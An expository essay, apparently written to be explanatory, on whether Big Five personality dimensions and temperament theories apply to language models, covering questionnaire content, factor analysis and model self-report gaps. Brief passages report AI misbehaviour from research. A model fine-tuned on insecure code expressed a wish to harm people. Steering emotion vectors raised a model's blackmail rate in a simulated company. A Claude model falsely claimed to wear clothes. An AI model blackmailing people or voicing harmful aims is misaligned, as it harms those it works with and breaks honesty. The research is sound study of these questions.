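# Which human personality dimensions can apply to language models

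## What a personality dimension is, and four ways it can depend on feeling or biology

Personality psychology studies the lasting ways in which people differ from one another. Its standard description, the Big Five, places each person on five dimensions: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Psychologists derived these dimensions from data about people and usually measure them with questionnaires. In recent years researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have reported the scores as personality profiles. The meaning of such a score depends on what must be true of a person or model for the dimension to apply, and this differs across the five dimensions.

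Suppose a chatbot has to rate, from 1 to 5, how well two statements describe it: "I get stressed out easily" and "I finish what I start". Someone could get evidence about the second by giving the chatbot fifty long tasks and counting how many it completes, regardless of what the chatbot is like inside. Testing the first requires deciding what stress would mean for a chatbot. If stress is a feeling, nobody knows how to check for it. If it is a bodily reaction, the chatbot can't have it because it has no body. But stress could also mean a change in how the chatbot works when a task goes badly, which someone could measure.

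### Traits, dimensions and aspects

A trait is a lasting tendency to feel, think or act in a certain way, on which individuals differ. *Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (DeYoung, 2014) gives a stricter definition. It treats traits as probabilistic, since even a very extraverted person has quiet hours. Most people's behavior varies widely over a day, though their averages hold steady from week to week. Traits are also responses to particular kinds of situation, such as rewards, threats, uncertainty or other people. We can't tell how someone handles threats from a week in which she meets none, or how a chatbot handles them from a week of formatting spreadsheets.

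DeYoung's remaining condition is that these situations have been part of human life long enough for humans to have evolved mechanisms for dealing with them. Taken literally, this excludes language models, because they didn't evolve. The broader definition drops this condition because it would rule out personality dimensions in language models without any measurement.

Researchers found the Big Five by studying which adjectives tend to describe the same people, on the assumption that language reflects the important differences between people (Hilger and Markett, 2021, *Personality network neuroscience*). Each of the five dimensions divides into two narrower parts, called aspects. In *Between Facets and Domains*, DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson (2007) analyzed 75 specific scales from two long questionnaires completed by 481 American adults. They found two distinct but correlated groupings within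 every dimension and wrote a ten-item test for each.

| Dimension | Aspects | An item for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism | volatility, withdrawal | "Get angry easily"; "Worry about things" |
| Extraversion | enthusiasm, assertiveness | "Laugh a lot"; "Take charge" |
| Agreeableness | compassion, politeness | "Sympathize with others' feelings"; "Respect authority" |
| Conscientiousness | industriousness, orderliness | "Finish what I start"; "Keep things tidy" |
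| Openness | openness, intellect | "Believe in the importance of art"; "Like to solve complex problems" |

Openness is the name of both a dimension and one of its aspects. "Finish what I start" is an industriousness item. The final test leaves out "Get stressed out easily" because it correlated about equally with volatility and withdrawal, the two aspects of neuroticism, and so marks neuroticism as a whole.

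### How factor analysis finds a dimension

Factor analysis is the statistical method behind these groupings. It starts from correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that express how closely two measurements rise and fall together. DeYoung and colleagues gave their items to 480 Canadian students, and four of the aspects correlated like this:

| | Volatility | Withdrawal | Compassion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
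| Withdrawal | .59 | | |
| Compassion | −.07 | .02 | |
| Politeness | −.32 | −.02 | .45 |

The measurements fall into two pairs. Students high in volatility tend to be high in withdrawal, and students high in compassion tend to be high in politeness, while most of the correlations between the two pairs are close to zero. In factor analysis, we assume that a few unobserved dimensions, called factors, underlie the scores. Each measurement has a loading on each factor, which is how strongly the measurement moves with that factor. If the factors are independent, the correlation between two measurements should equal the product of their loadings on each factor, added up over all the factors.

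In the student data, volatility loads .75 on a neuroticism factor and −.28 on an agreeableness factor. Withdrawal loads .84 and .14 on the same two factors, and politeness loads −.14 and .77. For volatility and withdrawal, the products of the loadings sum to .75 × .84 + (−.28) × .14, or .59, which is the observed correlation. For volatility and politeness, they sum to .75 × (−.14) + (−.28) × .77, or −.32, which also matches the observed correlation. The other three factors add almost nothing to either sum. So the method accounts even for the one sizable correlation between the clumps. Irritable people tend to be somewhat less polite, and most of that correlation comes from volatility's negative loading on agreeableness.

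Researchers can't tell from the arithmetic what a factor is, so they read the items and choose a name. A factor could come from a brain system, from upbringing or from a habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way. Hilger and Markett say it is still unsettled whether human traits correspond to separate neural systems. Factors also depend on the population tested, so the same items might not group together in the same way across fifty language models.

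### Why a chatbot can have tendencies

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, articles, forum posts and computer code. Much of that text is about people, and predicting it well requires some understanding of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to track what each character wants and knows. After pretraining, the network can produce many such characters.

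Post-training then works on one of them, the assistant. Developers feed the network dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its internal settings to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less so. The settings persist across conversations, so some kinds of reply are more likely than others whoever is asking. The effects can also spread well beyond the training examples. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which training a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code led it to express a wish to harm people. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, this wider change did not appear. They suggest that the network treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character would write it. They are unsure how complete this explanation is, but it would account for why an assistant might have something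 like a character instead of a set of unrelated habits.

It also gives a reason to be careful with what chatbots say about themselves. One Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Human text is full of people with clothes, bodies and moods, so an assistant trained on that text will sometimes talk as if it had them too.

### Felt emotion and functional emotion

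A felt emotion is pleasant or unpleasant to experience. A functional emotion is an internal state that influences behavior in some of the ways an emotion does, whether or not anything is felt. The best-known evidence for functional emotions in a language model comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They recorded the network's internal activity on the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a particular emotion, such as desperation.

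They could then strengthen or weaken a vector while the model was running. In a simulated company where the model had an opportunity for blackmail, strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and doing the reverse lowered it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues say this does not imply any subjective experience, and they list differences from human emotion. The model has no heartbeat or hormones, the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user and of fictional characters, and the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The team found no lasting mood stored in the network's activity.

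*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests whether the vectors capture emotion concepts or only emotional vocabulary. It uses static word vectors, a much older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Averaging those numbers over a story identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, even though the stories never named the emotion. Being able to read an emotion from a model's activity is therefore weaker evidence of emotion concepts than it sounds. This finding doesn't affect the blackmail result, because static word vectors have no behavior to steer.

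Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to the word "functional". They argue that emotions have two functions in people: interpreting a situation and reorganizing processing in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes what a person is motivated to do, and these effects last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see partial evidence of the interpreting in Claude and no evidence of the reorganizing. They require neither a body nor conscious feeling. They disagree with Anthropic about how much of what an emotion does a state must also do to be called a functional emotion. The steering experiments are enough under the looser definition used here, but not under theirs. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also does not attribute full emotions to models, judging that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion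 concepts.

Neither side's evidence settles whether Claude feels anything. In a steering experiment, researchers change an internal quantity and record what the model does next, and the results would look the same whether or not the model felt the state. A chatbot's own statements don't settle it either, because post-training shapes its denials of feeling as much as its claims to have feelings.

### Self-report and behavior

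Most of what psychologists know about human traits comes from self-report questionnaires, in which people answer questions about themselves. Hilger and Markett call these questionnaires the gold standard, provided researchers check them against other evidence, such as ratings by friends and behavior in experiments.

Models do badly on that check. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. He then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary user prompts. A panel of language models rated all of the replies, and 151 people rated a sample. The people and the panel agreed fairly well on how the models differed, with an average correlation of .51, but the models' self-descriptions correlated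 with the human ratings at only .09. Noise in the ratings cannot explain this, as it would still have allowed correlations of .55 or more. The gap was starkest for caution, where the raters saw clear differences between models but the models' self-descriptions had, if anything, a slight negative correlation with the ratings (−.14). Only wordiness showed some agreement, at .40, and even that is uncertain with 25 models.

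A model's questionnaire score is therefore evidence about how the model describes itself. Researchers need to test separately, for each trait, whether the score also predicts the model's behavior.

### Four questions for each dimension

The claim that "neuroticism depends on feeling" could be about a test, a concept or the human brain. It helps to separate these meanings and ask four questions about each dimension.

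A dimension can depend on feeling through the wording of its test items. All ten volatility items concern anger, moods or composure, while none of the ten industriousness items names an emotion. This matters because models differ in how willing they are to claim an inner life. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in their scores. That component partly reflected readiness to endorse statements about inner experience and partly a tendency to give socially desirable answers. A chatbot may therefore give "I get stressed out easily" a 1 because it is reluctant to claim inner experience or because that answer is socially desirable, so the rating may not be evidence about stress.

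Items that don't mention feelings can also fail to fit a language model. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I leave my belongings around", which is meant to measure orderliness but presupposes that the respondent has belongings. This is a problem of content validity, which is whether items describe the subject and the trait they are meant to describe. Rewording can sometimes fix it. Contreras began his items with "I tend to" and avoided "I feel".

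A trait can depend on feeling by definition. One test is to imagine someone who shows the behavior without the emotion. A person who completes every task but takes no satisfaction in it is still industrious. It is much harder to call someone neurotic who never feels angry, worried or sad. *A Psychobiological Framework for Personality Psychology*, DeYoung's summary of his own research, describes neuroticism as negative emotion, anxiety, vulnerability and irritability, and conscientiousness as organization, industriousness, diligence and constraint. Feeling can also be central to only part of a dimension. Within agreeableness, DeYoung and colleagues describe compassion as emotional attachment to others and politeness as a more reasoned respect for their needs.

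A personality dimension can depend on biology if the mechanism that produces the trait in humans requires a body. DeYoung traces traits to differences in how people pursue goals, in a cycle of activating a goal, choosing an action, carrying it out, interpreting the result and comparing it with the goal. In humans the brain does all this, but he holds that a theory can describe it usefully in psychological terms alone. If he is right, something without a brain might run a similar cycle. This is harder to argue for the parts of a trait that come from temperament, which consists of early-appearing, biologically based differences in reactivity and self-regulation. A model might also produce the same behavior through a quite different mechanism.

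Even when a personality dimension requires no feeling or body, it applies to language models only if they differ on it in a stable way. Courtesy would not distinguish models that were all equally courteous, and it would not be a trait of a model that lost it whenever a user rephrased a request. Zierahn and colleagues compared published results with six marks of a human trait, including stability over time and consistency across situations, and concluded that models fully meet none of them. They found that scores shift with the prompt and that most models give similar, flattering profiles. However, their review relies heavily on questionnaires, and human raters in Contreras's study saw differences in caution that did not appear in the models' own answers.

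The answers can differ within a single aspect. Assertiveness items such as "Take charge" and "Am the first to act" describe conduct, and taking the lead doesn't by definition require a feeling. But Hilger and Markett expect the human brain basis of extraversion, which includes assertiveness, to involve regions that process rewards and social signals. A language model has no such regions. A researcher could still give twenty models a series of group tasks, record which ones propose a plan unasked and which wait for instructions, and repeat the experiment a month later with new tasks. If the models kept roughly the same order, they would differ in assertiveness as the items describe it. The same experiment would be little help in measuring enthusiasm, the other aspect of extraversion, because one of its items is "Show my feelings when I'm happy".

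## How much of each dimension is feeling, action, thought or desire

Personality questionnaires mix items about what people do with items about what they feel, in proportions that vary by dimension. *What Do We Assess When We Assess a Big 5 Trait?* (Pytlik Zillig, Hemenover and Dienstbier, 2002) estimated how much of each of 476 items from four Big Five questionnaires concerned feeling, action or thought.

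The NEO-PI-R was the largest of the four, with 240 items. A literature search found more than 400 mentions of it and its related versions, and no more than 50 of any other specific questionnaire. The other items came from two adjective lists, with 100 and 92 items, and from the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which uses short phrases.

### How the raters scored an item

Each rater divided 100 percentage points among the kinds of content in an item. Behavior meant actions that someone else could observe, including passive ones such as watching television. Cognition meant thoughts, beliefs and ways of thinking. Affect meant internal states with a positive or negative value, in which Pytlik Zillig and colleagues included preferences as well as moods and emotions. Raters could also give points to bodily content, but the questionnaires hardly mention the body, so raters used this category too rarely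 for the team to analyze it.

On average, raters judged the Big Five Inventory item "Is generally trusting" to be 37% affect, 12% behavior and 52% cognition (rounded). They treated trust mostly as a matter of thought, presumably the belief that others are honest, though it may also involve a warm feeling toward them. A researcher could look for something like that belief in a chatbot by having users make claims it can't verify, such as that they are nurses, and recording how often it accepts the claims.

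The item "Generates a lot of enthusiasm" received 50% affect, 50% behavior and no cognition. Enthusiastic behavior is as easy to observe in a chatbot's replies as in a person, but it is much harder to find out whether the chatbot feels any enthusiasm. When a chatbot rates itself on this item, it gives one number for both, so nobody can tell whether the number reflects feeling or behavior.

The three psychologists rated all 476 items. To check whether others would judge the items similarly, they had six other experts and 27 students rate the NEO-PI-R too. Individual students disagreed a good deal. Even after excluding eight students who had used the percentages in odd ways, the average correlation between two students was .43 for affect, .55 for behavior and .39 for cognition.

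Averages are more reliable than individual ratings because raters' quirks partly cancel out. If *n* raters correlate with each other at *r* on average, their combined rating has a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which is the correlation we would expect with the combined rating of a similar group. For the affect ratings of the 19 remaining students, this is 19 × .43 / (1 + 18 × .43), or .93. The students' average is therefore much more reliable than any one student's rating. It also agreed fairly well with the averages of both expert groups on which items were high or low in each kind of content.

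The exact percentages are less certain than the ordering. The overall figures come from the three psychologists, because only they rated every item. On the NEO-PI-R, they saw bigger differences between the dimensions than the other raters did, which they attributed to their greater sensitivity to the distinctions. But they had also worked out the definitions together, and they expected from the start that neuroticism would be high in affect and openness high in cognition, so the true differences may be somewhat smaller than the ones they reported.

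### What each dimension contains

| Dimension | Largest content | Other content | Differences between questionnaires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism | Affect, 70% | A little behavior and cognition | Affect is 68% in the NEO-PI-R and 93% in its short form |
| Extraversion | Behavior, 53% | Affect, 38% | The NEO versions have the most affect |
| Conscientiousness | Behavior, 68% | Cognition, 26% | Small |
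| Openness | Cognition | Affect or behavior | Affect reaches 35% in the NEO versions |
| Agreeableness | Mixed | Mixed | The largest of any dimension |

Affect makes up more than two thirds of neuroticism but only about 6% of conscientiousness, a figure found by subtracting the other percentages for conscientiousness from 100. The four questionnaires agreed best on these two dimensions, although their designers worked from different theories and used different formats.

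Short questionnaires hint at what test designers consider central to a trait, because designers who have to cut most of the items tend to keep the most typical ones. In the 60-item version of the 240-item NEO-PI-R, neuroticism is measured almost entirely by items about feelings. Extraversion, by contrast, has the most behavioral content in the Big Five Inventory, which aims to cover only the most typical features of each trait. This is evidence against the view, held by some psychologists, that positive emotion is the core of extraversion, though it doesn't refute it.

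The mix of feeling, action and thought in agreeableness depends heavily on the questionnaire. The adjective lists contain more items about feeling, the Big Five Inventory more about action, and the NEO-PI-R more about thought than the adjective lists. Pytlik Zillig and colleagues suggest that many of the items about thought may be statements of belief. Two chatbot studies could both report "agreeableness" even though one mostly measured descriptions of kind feelings and the other mostly measured opinions about human nature.

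In the NEO-PI-R, behavior makes up 20% of neuroticism, and nearly all of that comes from one subscale, impulsivity. If a researcher decided that chatbots have no feelings and kept only the behavioral items, the test would mostly measure impulsivity. A chatbot could then score high on neuroticism by acting before it had read the whole request, without showing anything like worry or sadness.

### Separating the kinds of content

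The percentages for a whole dimension don't show how the content is distributed over the items. Ten items that are each half affect and half behavior produce the same total as five items purely about affect and five purely about behavior. A researcher who wants to remove the affect can delete the five pure affect items, but deleting a mixed item like "generates a lot of enthusiasm" also removes some behavior.

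Wilt and Revelle (2015) argue in *Affect, Behaviour, Cognition and Desire in the Big Five* that psychologists define traits as patterns of affect, behavior, cognition and sometimes desire, but build tests that don't reflect this definition. They looked for pure items, which each have only one of these four kinds of content. Psychology students rated the items of two public-domain questionnaires for all four. In his conference slides, *Affect, Behavior, Cognition, and Desire in the Big Five* (Wilt, 2015), Wilt describes the 140 pure items that were then selected, seven for each kind of content in each dimension.

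Wilt also shows how the idea of a trait has widened. The Greek philosopher Theophrastus wrote character sketches, such as the chatty man, that described behavior. Galen's four temperaments added feeling, and the Dutch psychologist Gerard Heymans later used dimensions that also covered desire and thought.

Giving desire its own category is useful when the subject is a language model. Under the broader 2002 definition, "Like order" counts at least partly as affect, because it expresses a preference. But choices can also show a preference. A researcher could give a model a hundred chances to tidy a folder of files or leave it alone, and count how often it tidies. Consistent choices would be evidence of a preference that helps predict the model's behavior, but they wouldn't show whether the model enjoys a tidy folder.

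For their second study, Wilt and Revelle used answers from 11,489 visitors to a personality website. Each visitor answered only some of the 140 items, but the selections varied, so the researchers could estimate the correlation between every pair of items from the people who had answered both. They then compared each item with the total for its dimension, such as neuroticism, and with the total for its kind of content within that dimension, such as the affective part of neuroticism.

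They corrected these correlations for overlap, because including an item in the total raises its correlation with that total. In a seven-item scale, even uncorrelated items would each correlate 1/√7, or .38, with the total if they were equally variable, so without the correction they could look like a scale.

Finally, they ran a factor analysis on the scales. If the affect, behavior, cognition and desire scales for neuroticism load together on one factor, a person's behavioral score helps predict the feelings that usually accompany the behavior. If the affect scales of all five dimensions load together instead, the kind of content matters more than the trait. Wilt left open whether balancing a test across all four kinds improves it. He suggested that individual traits may mainly involve one or two kinds, in which case a balanced test would define each trait too broadly.

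Some older evidence suggests that people's traits can be measured without asking about feelings. In 1997 work cited by Pytlik Zillig and colleagues, the psychologist J. A. Johnson found very little difference in validity between behavioral items and items about thoughts and feelings, though the behavioral items did better for extraversion. This makes sense if people's feelings and actions usually go together. Someone who talks to everyone at a party probably likes company, so a question about either will identify much the same people.

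### Removing the feelings from two scales

The IPIP, or International Personality Item Pool, is a public-domain collection of questionnaire items that anyone may edit. Its 50-item sample questionnaire has ten items for each dimension. Neuroticism appears there under the name of its opposite, emotional stability, so a high score means a calm person. Applying the 2002 definition of affect to two of the scales gives this result:

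| Scale | Items about affect | Items left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional stability | "Get stressed out easily"; "Am relaxed most of the time"; "Seldom feel blue"; "Get upset easily"; "Change my mood a lot"; "Have frequent mood swings"; "Get irritated easily"; "Often feel blue" | "Worry about things"; "Am easily disturbed" |
| Conscientiousness | "Like order" | "Am always prepared"; "Leave my belongings around"; "Pay attention to details"; "Make a mess of things"; "Get chores done right away"; "Often forget to put things back in their proper place"; "Shirk my duties"; "Follow a schedule"; "Am exacting in my work" |

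Even the two remaining items on the emotional stability scale are doubtful. Worry is partly a pattern of thought, since a worrier keeps returning to what might go wrong, but most people would also call it a feeling. "Am easily disturbed" can be kept only if "disturbed" means "interrupted". This is easy to test in a chatbot by adding irrelevant material to its instructions and seeing whether its work suffers. However, the test would measure how easily the chatbot is distracted, which wouldn't by itself show that it is neurotic.

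The definition of affect removes only one conscientiousness item, but three of the other nine have the content validity problem that Zierahn and colleagues pointed out in "Leave my belongings around", since a chatbot normally has no belongings, chores or objects to put back. Most of the remaining six could apply to a software agent as they stand. However, three of the four removed items concern tidiness, so those six are weighted toward careful and reliable work. A researcher who wanted to measure the whole dimension would have to write new tidiness items, perhaps about how an agent names its files or whether it deletes temporary ones.

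Shorter scales are also noisier. The formula for combining raters applies to items too, with *n* as the number of items and *r* as their average correlation. If the items correlate at .40, a ten-item scale has a reliability of .87, a six-item scale .80, and a two-item scale only .57. So the reduced conscientiousness scale would remain usable in people, but the reduced emotional stability scale would be poor even if both items measured the right thing.

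The instructions are another obstacle, unrelated to feeling. Respondents have to describe themselves in relation to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. A chatbot has no such group, so its rating of 4 for "Am exacting in my work" could be relative to other chatbots, to human workers or to no particular group.

A researcher could try to make neuroticism apply to language models by writing new items about how anxious people behave, such as checking things repeatedly. Someone who goes back three times to see whether the door is locked is probably anxious. But a coding agent that runs the same tests three times may do so because its post-training rewarded verified answers. In coding agents, repeated checking might correlate with careful planning and accurate reports, in which case it would belong under conscientiousness.

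This limits how far Johnson's finding applies to language models. Behavioral items can stand in for affective ones in people because the two are correlated, but they may not be correlated in models. Researchers would have to test many models to find out whether repeated checking correlates with the other supposed signs of neuroticism, such as giving up after criticism or seeing threats in harmless requests.

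### From the wording of items to the nature of traits

Pytlik Zillig and colleagues describe how psychologists measure traits and leave open how they should. They mention that conscientiousness may involve a good deal of feeling, such as guilt over unfinished work, and that test designers may have neglected it. Cognitive items for neuroticism and extraversion may be missing too. If test designers have neglected such items, psychologists need more balanced questionnaires, and the 68% figure for behavior reflects a habit of test design.

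Conscientiousness items might be about conduct because conduct is what other people notice and care about. The Big Five's origin in everyday words, rather than in a particular theory (John et al., 2008), gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Effects of Variable Selection*, Saucier (1997) describes personality attributes as observable and socially meaningful, and treats the study of everyday words as a way to describe personality without explaining it. People who share an office need to know whether a colleague will finish the report, and have less use for a word that distinguishes colleagues who finish it gladly from those who finish it out of dread.

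That explanation works less well for neuroticism. Neuroticism items are overwhelmingly about moods and emotions, even though moods are harder to observe than unfinished reports. If everyday language described only what observers can see, many more of these items would be about behavior, such as slamming doors or canceling plans. People also need words to describe themselves, and other people's moods matter to those who live with them. So the difference between the dimensions probably reflects the traits themselves as well as what observers can see.

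The agreement between the questionnaires also suggests that the percentages aren't just one designer's habit, because another designer's questionnaire should then have given a different pattern. However, the questionnaires aren't fully independent. The two adjective lists share 26 items, more than a quarter of the shorter list, and all four questionnaires are based on related ideas about the same five dimensions. Their agreement is good evidence about what psychologists mean by neuroticism and conscientiousness, but weaker evidence about what produces those traits in people.

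For language models, the percentages are most useful for predicting how questionnaire scores could go wrong. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models differ in how readily they endorse statements about inner experience, which should distort neuroticism scores far more than conscientiousness scores. One test would be to give a model the same questionnaire twice, once with an instruction to deny having feelings and once without it. The neuroticism score should change more than the conscientiousness score. Conscientiousness scores could still be inflated, since a model can easily deny an item like "Shirk my duties" whether or not the denial is true.

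The figures are averages over items, not shares of a trait, so the 30% for neuroticism doesn't mean that a model can have 30% of it. In the NEO-PI-R, much of that 30% is impulsivity. The large behavioral share of conscientiousness means that researchers can look for the trait by watching what models do, not that models have it. They might find that models hardly differ, or that a model careful with code is careless with references.

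Pytlik Zillig and colleagues suggest that if observers are better judges of people's behavior, and people are better judges of their own thoughts and feelings, then friends and colleagues may rate conscientiousness more accurately, while self-reports may be more accurate for neuroticism and openness. The advice about conscientiousness carries over well to chatbots, since anyone can read their replies and check their work. The advice about self-reports doesn't, because models' descriptions of their own conduct in Contreras's study had almost no relation to how human readers rated that conduct, and there is no obvious reason to trust the same models more about their feelings. Psychologists rely on self-report most for neuroticism, but it is the kind of evidence that has held up worst in language models.

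## Temperament: whether a trait needs a body or only a function

Conscientiousness items mostly describe conduct, so we can rate a colleague on them without knowing about her brain. The trait may still have biological causes. Whether a language model can have it depends partly on whether those causes are essential to the trait or are just how humans happen to produce it. Psychologists have long studied the biological side of personality under the name "temperament".

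### Temperament in infants

The psychiatrists Stella Chess and Alexander Thomas interviewed the parents of 22 infants, starting when the babies were three to six months old, about how they behaved in different situations. According to Rothbart (2012) in *Advances in Temperament*, a colleague sorted the descriptions of the babies' reactions into nine categories: activity level, rhythmicity, approach or withdrawal, adaptability, threshold, intensity, mood, distractibility and attention span. Rhythmicity, which concerns how regularly a baby sleeps and gets hungry, has no counterpart in a chatbot. Adaptability might have one, which a researcher could test by changing the required format halfway through a task and counting how many replies the chatbot needs to adjust.

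In Rothbart's account, temperament consists of reactivity and self-regulation, both influenced by genes, maturation and experience. Reactivity covers emotional, motor and attentional responses. Researchers measure how quickly a reaction starts, how strong it gets, how fast it peaks and how long the child takes to recover. Self-regulation modulates these reactions, as when a child turns away from something frightening or, later in development, deliberately controls their attention.

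Temperament appears early but develops in stages. Fear becomes distinct from general distress at around seven to ten months, and deliberate control of attention develops over the preschool years and beyond. Some early reactions still predict later ones. In a Swiss study that Rothbart describes, researchers filmed babies of three to four months as a black ball descended into view. Babies who tensed up and became distressed were more likely to be shy at 7 and 14. In *Children's Behavioral Styles*, Caspi et al. linked examiners' observations of three-year-olds to their personalities 23 years later, as described by the participants themselves and by people who knew them.

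Psychologists disagree about whether biology belongs in the definition of temperament. *Conceptual comparison of constructs as first step in data harmonization* compares several definitions. Thomas and Chess defined temperament as the style of behavior, or how someone does things, and a chatbot can have a style. Buss and Plomin defined it as inherited traits that appear early in life, which excludes anything that inherits nothing. Rothbart's definition requires a biological basis, but it also names two functions, reacting and regulating, that a machine might perform. Researchers who agree about everything a model does could therefore still disagree about whether it has a temperament.

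### Biology in all five dimensions

Costa and McCrae (2019), in *The Five Factor Theory of Personality*, claim that all five dimensions are biologically based "basic tendencies". They classify habits, skills, attitudes and relationships as adaptations, which people develop as their basic tendencies interact with their culture and circumstances. For example, a need for variety is a basic tendency within openness, an interest in travel is an adaptation, and going on an Antarctic cruise is behavior. Other people can see the cruise, but everyone, including the traveler, has to infer the need for variety.

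In this theory, a chatbot that finishes 48 of 50 tasks has behaved conscientiously, but this is only evidence that it has the trait. We would also need to know whether it persisted because of a lasting tendency or because its instructions demanded it.

Costa and McCrae conclude that the environment doesn't shape traits directly. They cite three findings: researchers have found the same five factors in every culture they have studied, parents' treatment of their children has little lasting effect on traits, and traits are generally stable through adult life. Their conclusion goes somewhat beyond this evidence, because people everywhere have to cooperate, compete and raise children, and these shared experiences could partly explain the similarity across cultures. They also say that the mechanisms connecting genes and brains to traits are "not yet specified".

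Some psychologists use the same five dimensions but reject the whole approach. Costa and McCrae discuss one of them, Robert Hogan, who regards personality attributes as categories people use to evaluate one another. If Hogan is right, a chatbot could have a personality as soon as people judged it in those terms, whatever was going on inside it.

The best evidence for a biological contribution comes from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins correlate at .45 on agreeableness and fraternal twins at .25. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, the difference comes from the extra shared genes. Doubling that difference gives an estimated heritability of 2 × (.45 − .25) = .40, meaning that genetic differences would account for 40% of the variation in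 agreeableness among those people.

*Heritability of personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015) combined 62 independent results and found an average heritability of .40. Twin studies gave .47, but studies of families and adopted children gave only .22. Part of the gap may come from genes that act in combination, since identical twins share whole combinations and other relatives mostly don't. People may also treat identical twins more alike, which would inflate the twin estimates.

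These averages mix several models of personality. *Heritability of the Big Five Personality Dimensions and Their Facets* (Jang, Livesley and Vernon, 1996) used 250 pairs of twins to estimate heritability for each Big Five dimension: 41% for neuroticism, 53% for extraversion, 61% for openness, 41% for agreeableness and 44% for conscientiousness. With so few pairs, the differences between these figures are uncertain. Still, conscientiousness and agreeableness appear to be about as heritable as neuroticism, even though neuroticism items are mostly about feelings and conscientiousness items rarely are. So a trait that psychologists describe by behavior can still have a biological basis.

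Brain studies support the same conclusion. The review *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer's disease* (Bednorz and Religa, 2026) reports that agreeableness is associated with larger volume in brain regions involved in understanding other people's intentions, and conscientiousness with larger volume in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and voluntary control. However, a trait can be linked to the brain without being closely linked to emotion. *Affective super-traits and/or individual patterns* (Deak, Inhof and colleagues, 2024) compares the Big Five with six emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp located deep in the brain, including fear, anger and care. Earlier research connected four of the five dimensions to these systems. Conscientiousness had the least direct connection, and Deak and colleagues consider it probably the most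 cognitive of the five.

None of this shows that a language model can't have the traits. Heritability is about why people differ, and it doesn't establish what else could produce similar differences. Genes help explain why some people run faster than others, but cars differ in speed without genes. To find out whether personality can also vary without genes, we need a theory of what the biology does.

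### Arousal, approach and conflict

The psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed one of the first detailed theories of how personality depends on the nervous system. *Mediating Effect of Trait Emotional Intelligence Between the Behavioral Activation System* (Merchán-Clavellino, Alameda-Bailén and colleagues, 2019) summarizes his view that extraversion depends on how reactive the central nervous system is, and neuroticism on a loop connecting the cerebral cortex to the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. He thought introverts' brains become aroused more easily, so a loud party soon becomes too much for them, while extraverts need more stimulation to reach a comfortable level.

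Eysenck's theory would apply to a machine only if the machine had a general level of activation that rose and fell, and acted to keep that level within a preferred range. An ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word, whether it is reading about a riot or a tax form. It may write more before answering a hard question, but that resembles effort more than arousal. Engineers could build a system that sought more input when its activity fell too low, and the theory would fit that system better than it fits today's chatbots.

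General reactivity was hard to measure even in biology. Rothbart describes how Russian researchers following Ivan Pavlov tried to measure the overall strength of people's nervous systems, but found that a person's sensitivity could differ between hearing and sight. A model's reactivity might also depend on the type of input, so that its answers change a lot when a user is rude but barely change when a question is reworded.

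Jeffrey Gray kept Eysenck's two dimensions but argued that the axes were in the wrong place. He turned them by 45 degrees, so that the basic dimensions became anxiety and impulsivity. If *N* and *E* are a person's neuroticism and extraversion, expressed as standard deviations above or below average, the new scores are:

- anxiety = (*N* − *E*) / √2
- impulsivity = (*N* + *E*) / √2

Someone one standard deviation above average in neuroticism and one below in extraversion scores 1.41 on anxiety and 0 on impulsivity. If that person's extraversion were one above average instead, the two scores would swap. The rotation loses no information, so we can't determine from questionnaire scores alone which pair of axes is basic. Hilger and Markett note that Gray based his revision on drug studies and on experiments with brain-damaged animals. Researchers who want to use Gray's axes for language models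 would need another reason to prefer them, because those experiments provide no evidence about how a model works.

Gray connected each axis to a brain system. The behavioral activation system, which is sensitive in impulsive people, responds to signs of reward or of escape from punishment. It directs attention toward the source and drives the animal to approach. The behavioral inhibition system, which is sensitive in anxious people, responds to signs of punishment, to missing rewards and to anything new. It compares what is happening with what it had predicted, interrupts the current action and increases attention to the surroundings.

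In a later version, Gray and Neil McNaughton assigned escape from threats to a third system, for fight, flight and freezing. The inhibition system now detected and resolved conflicts between approach and avoidance. When a mouse smells both food and a cat, the approach system drives it toward the food, the fight-flight-freeze system drives it away from the cat, and the inhibition system makes it stop and sniff.

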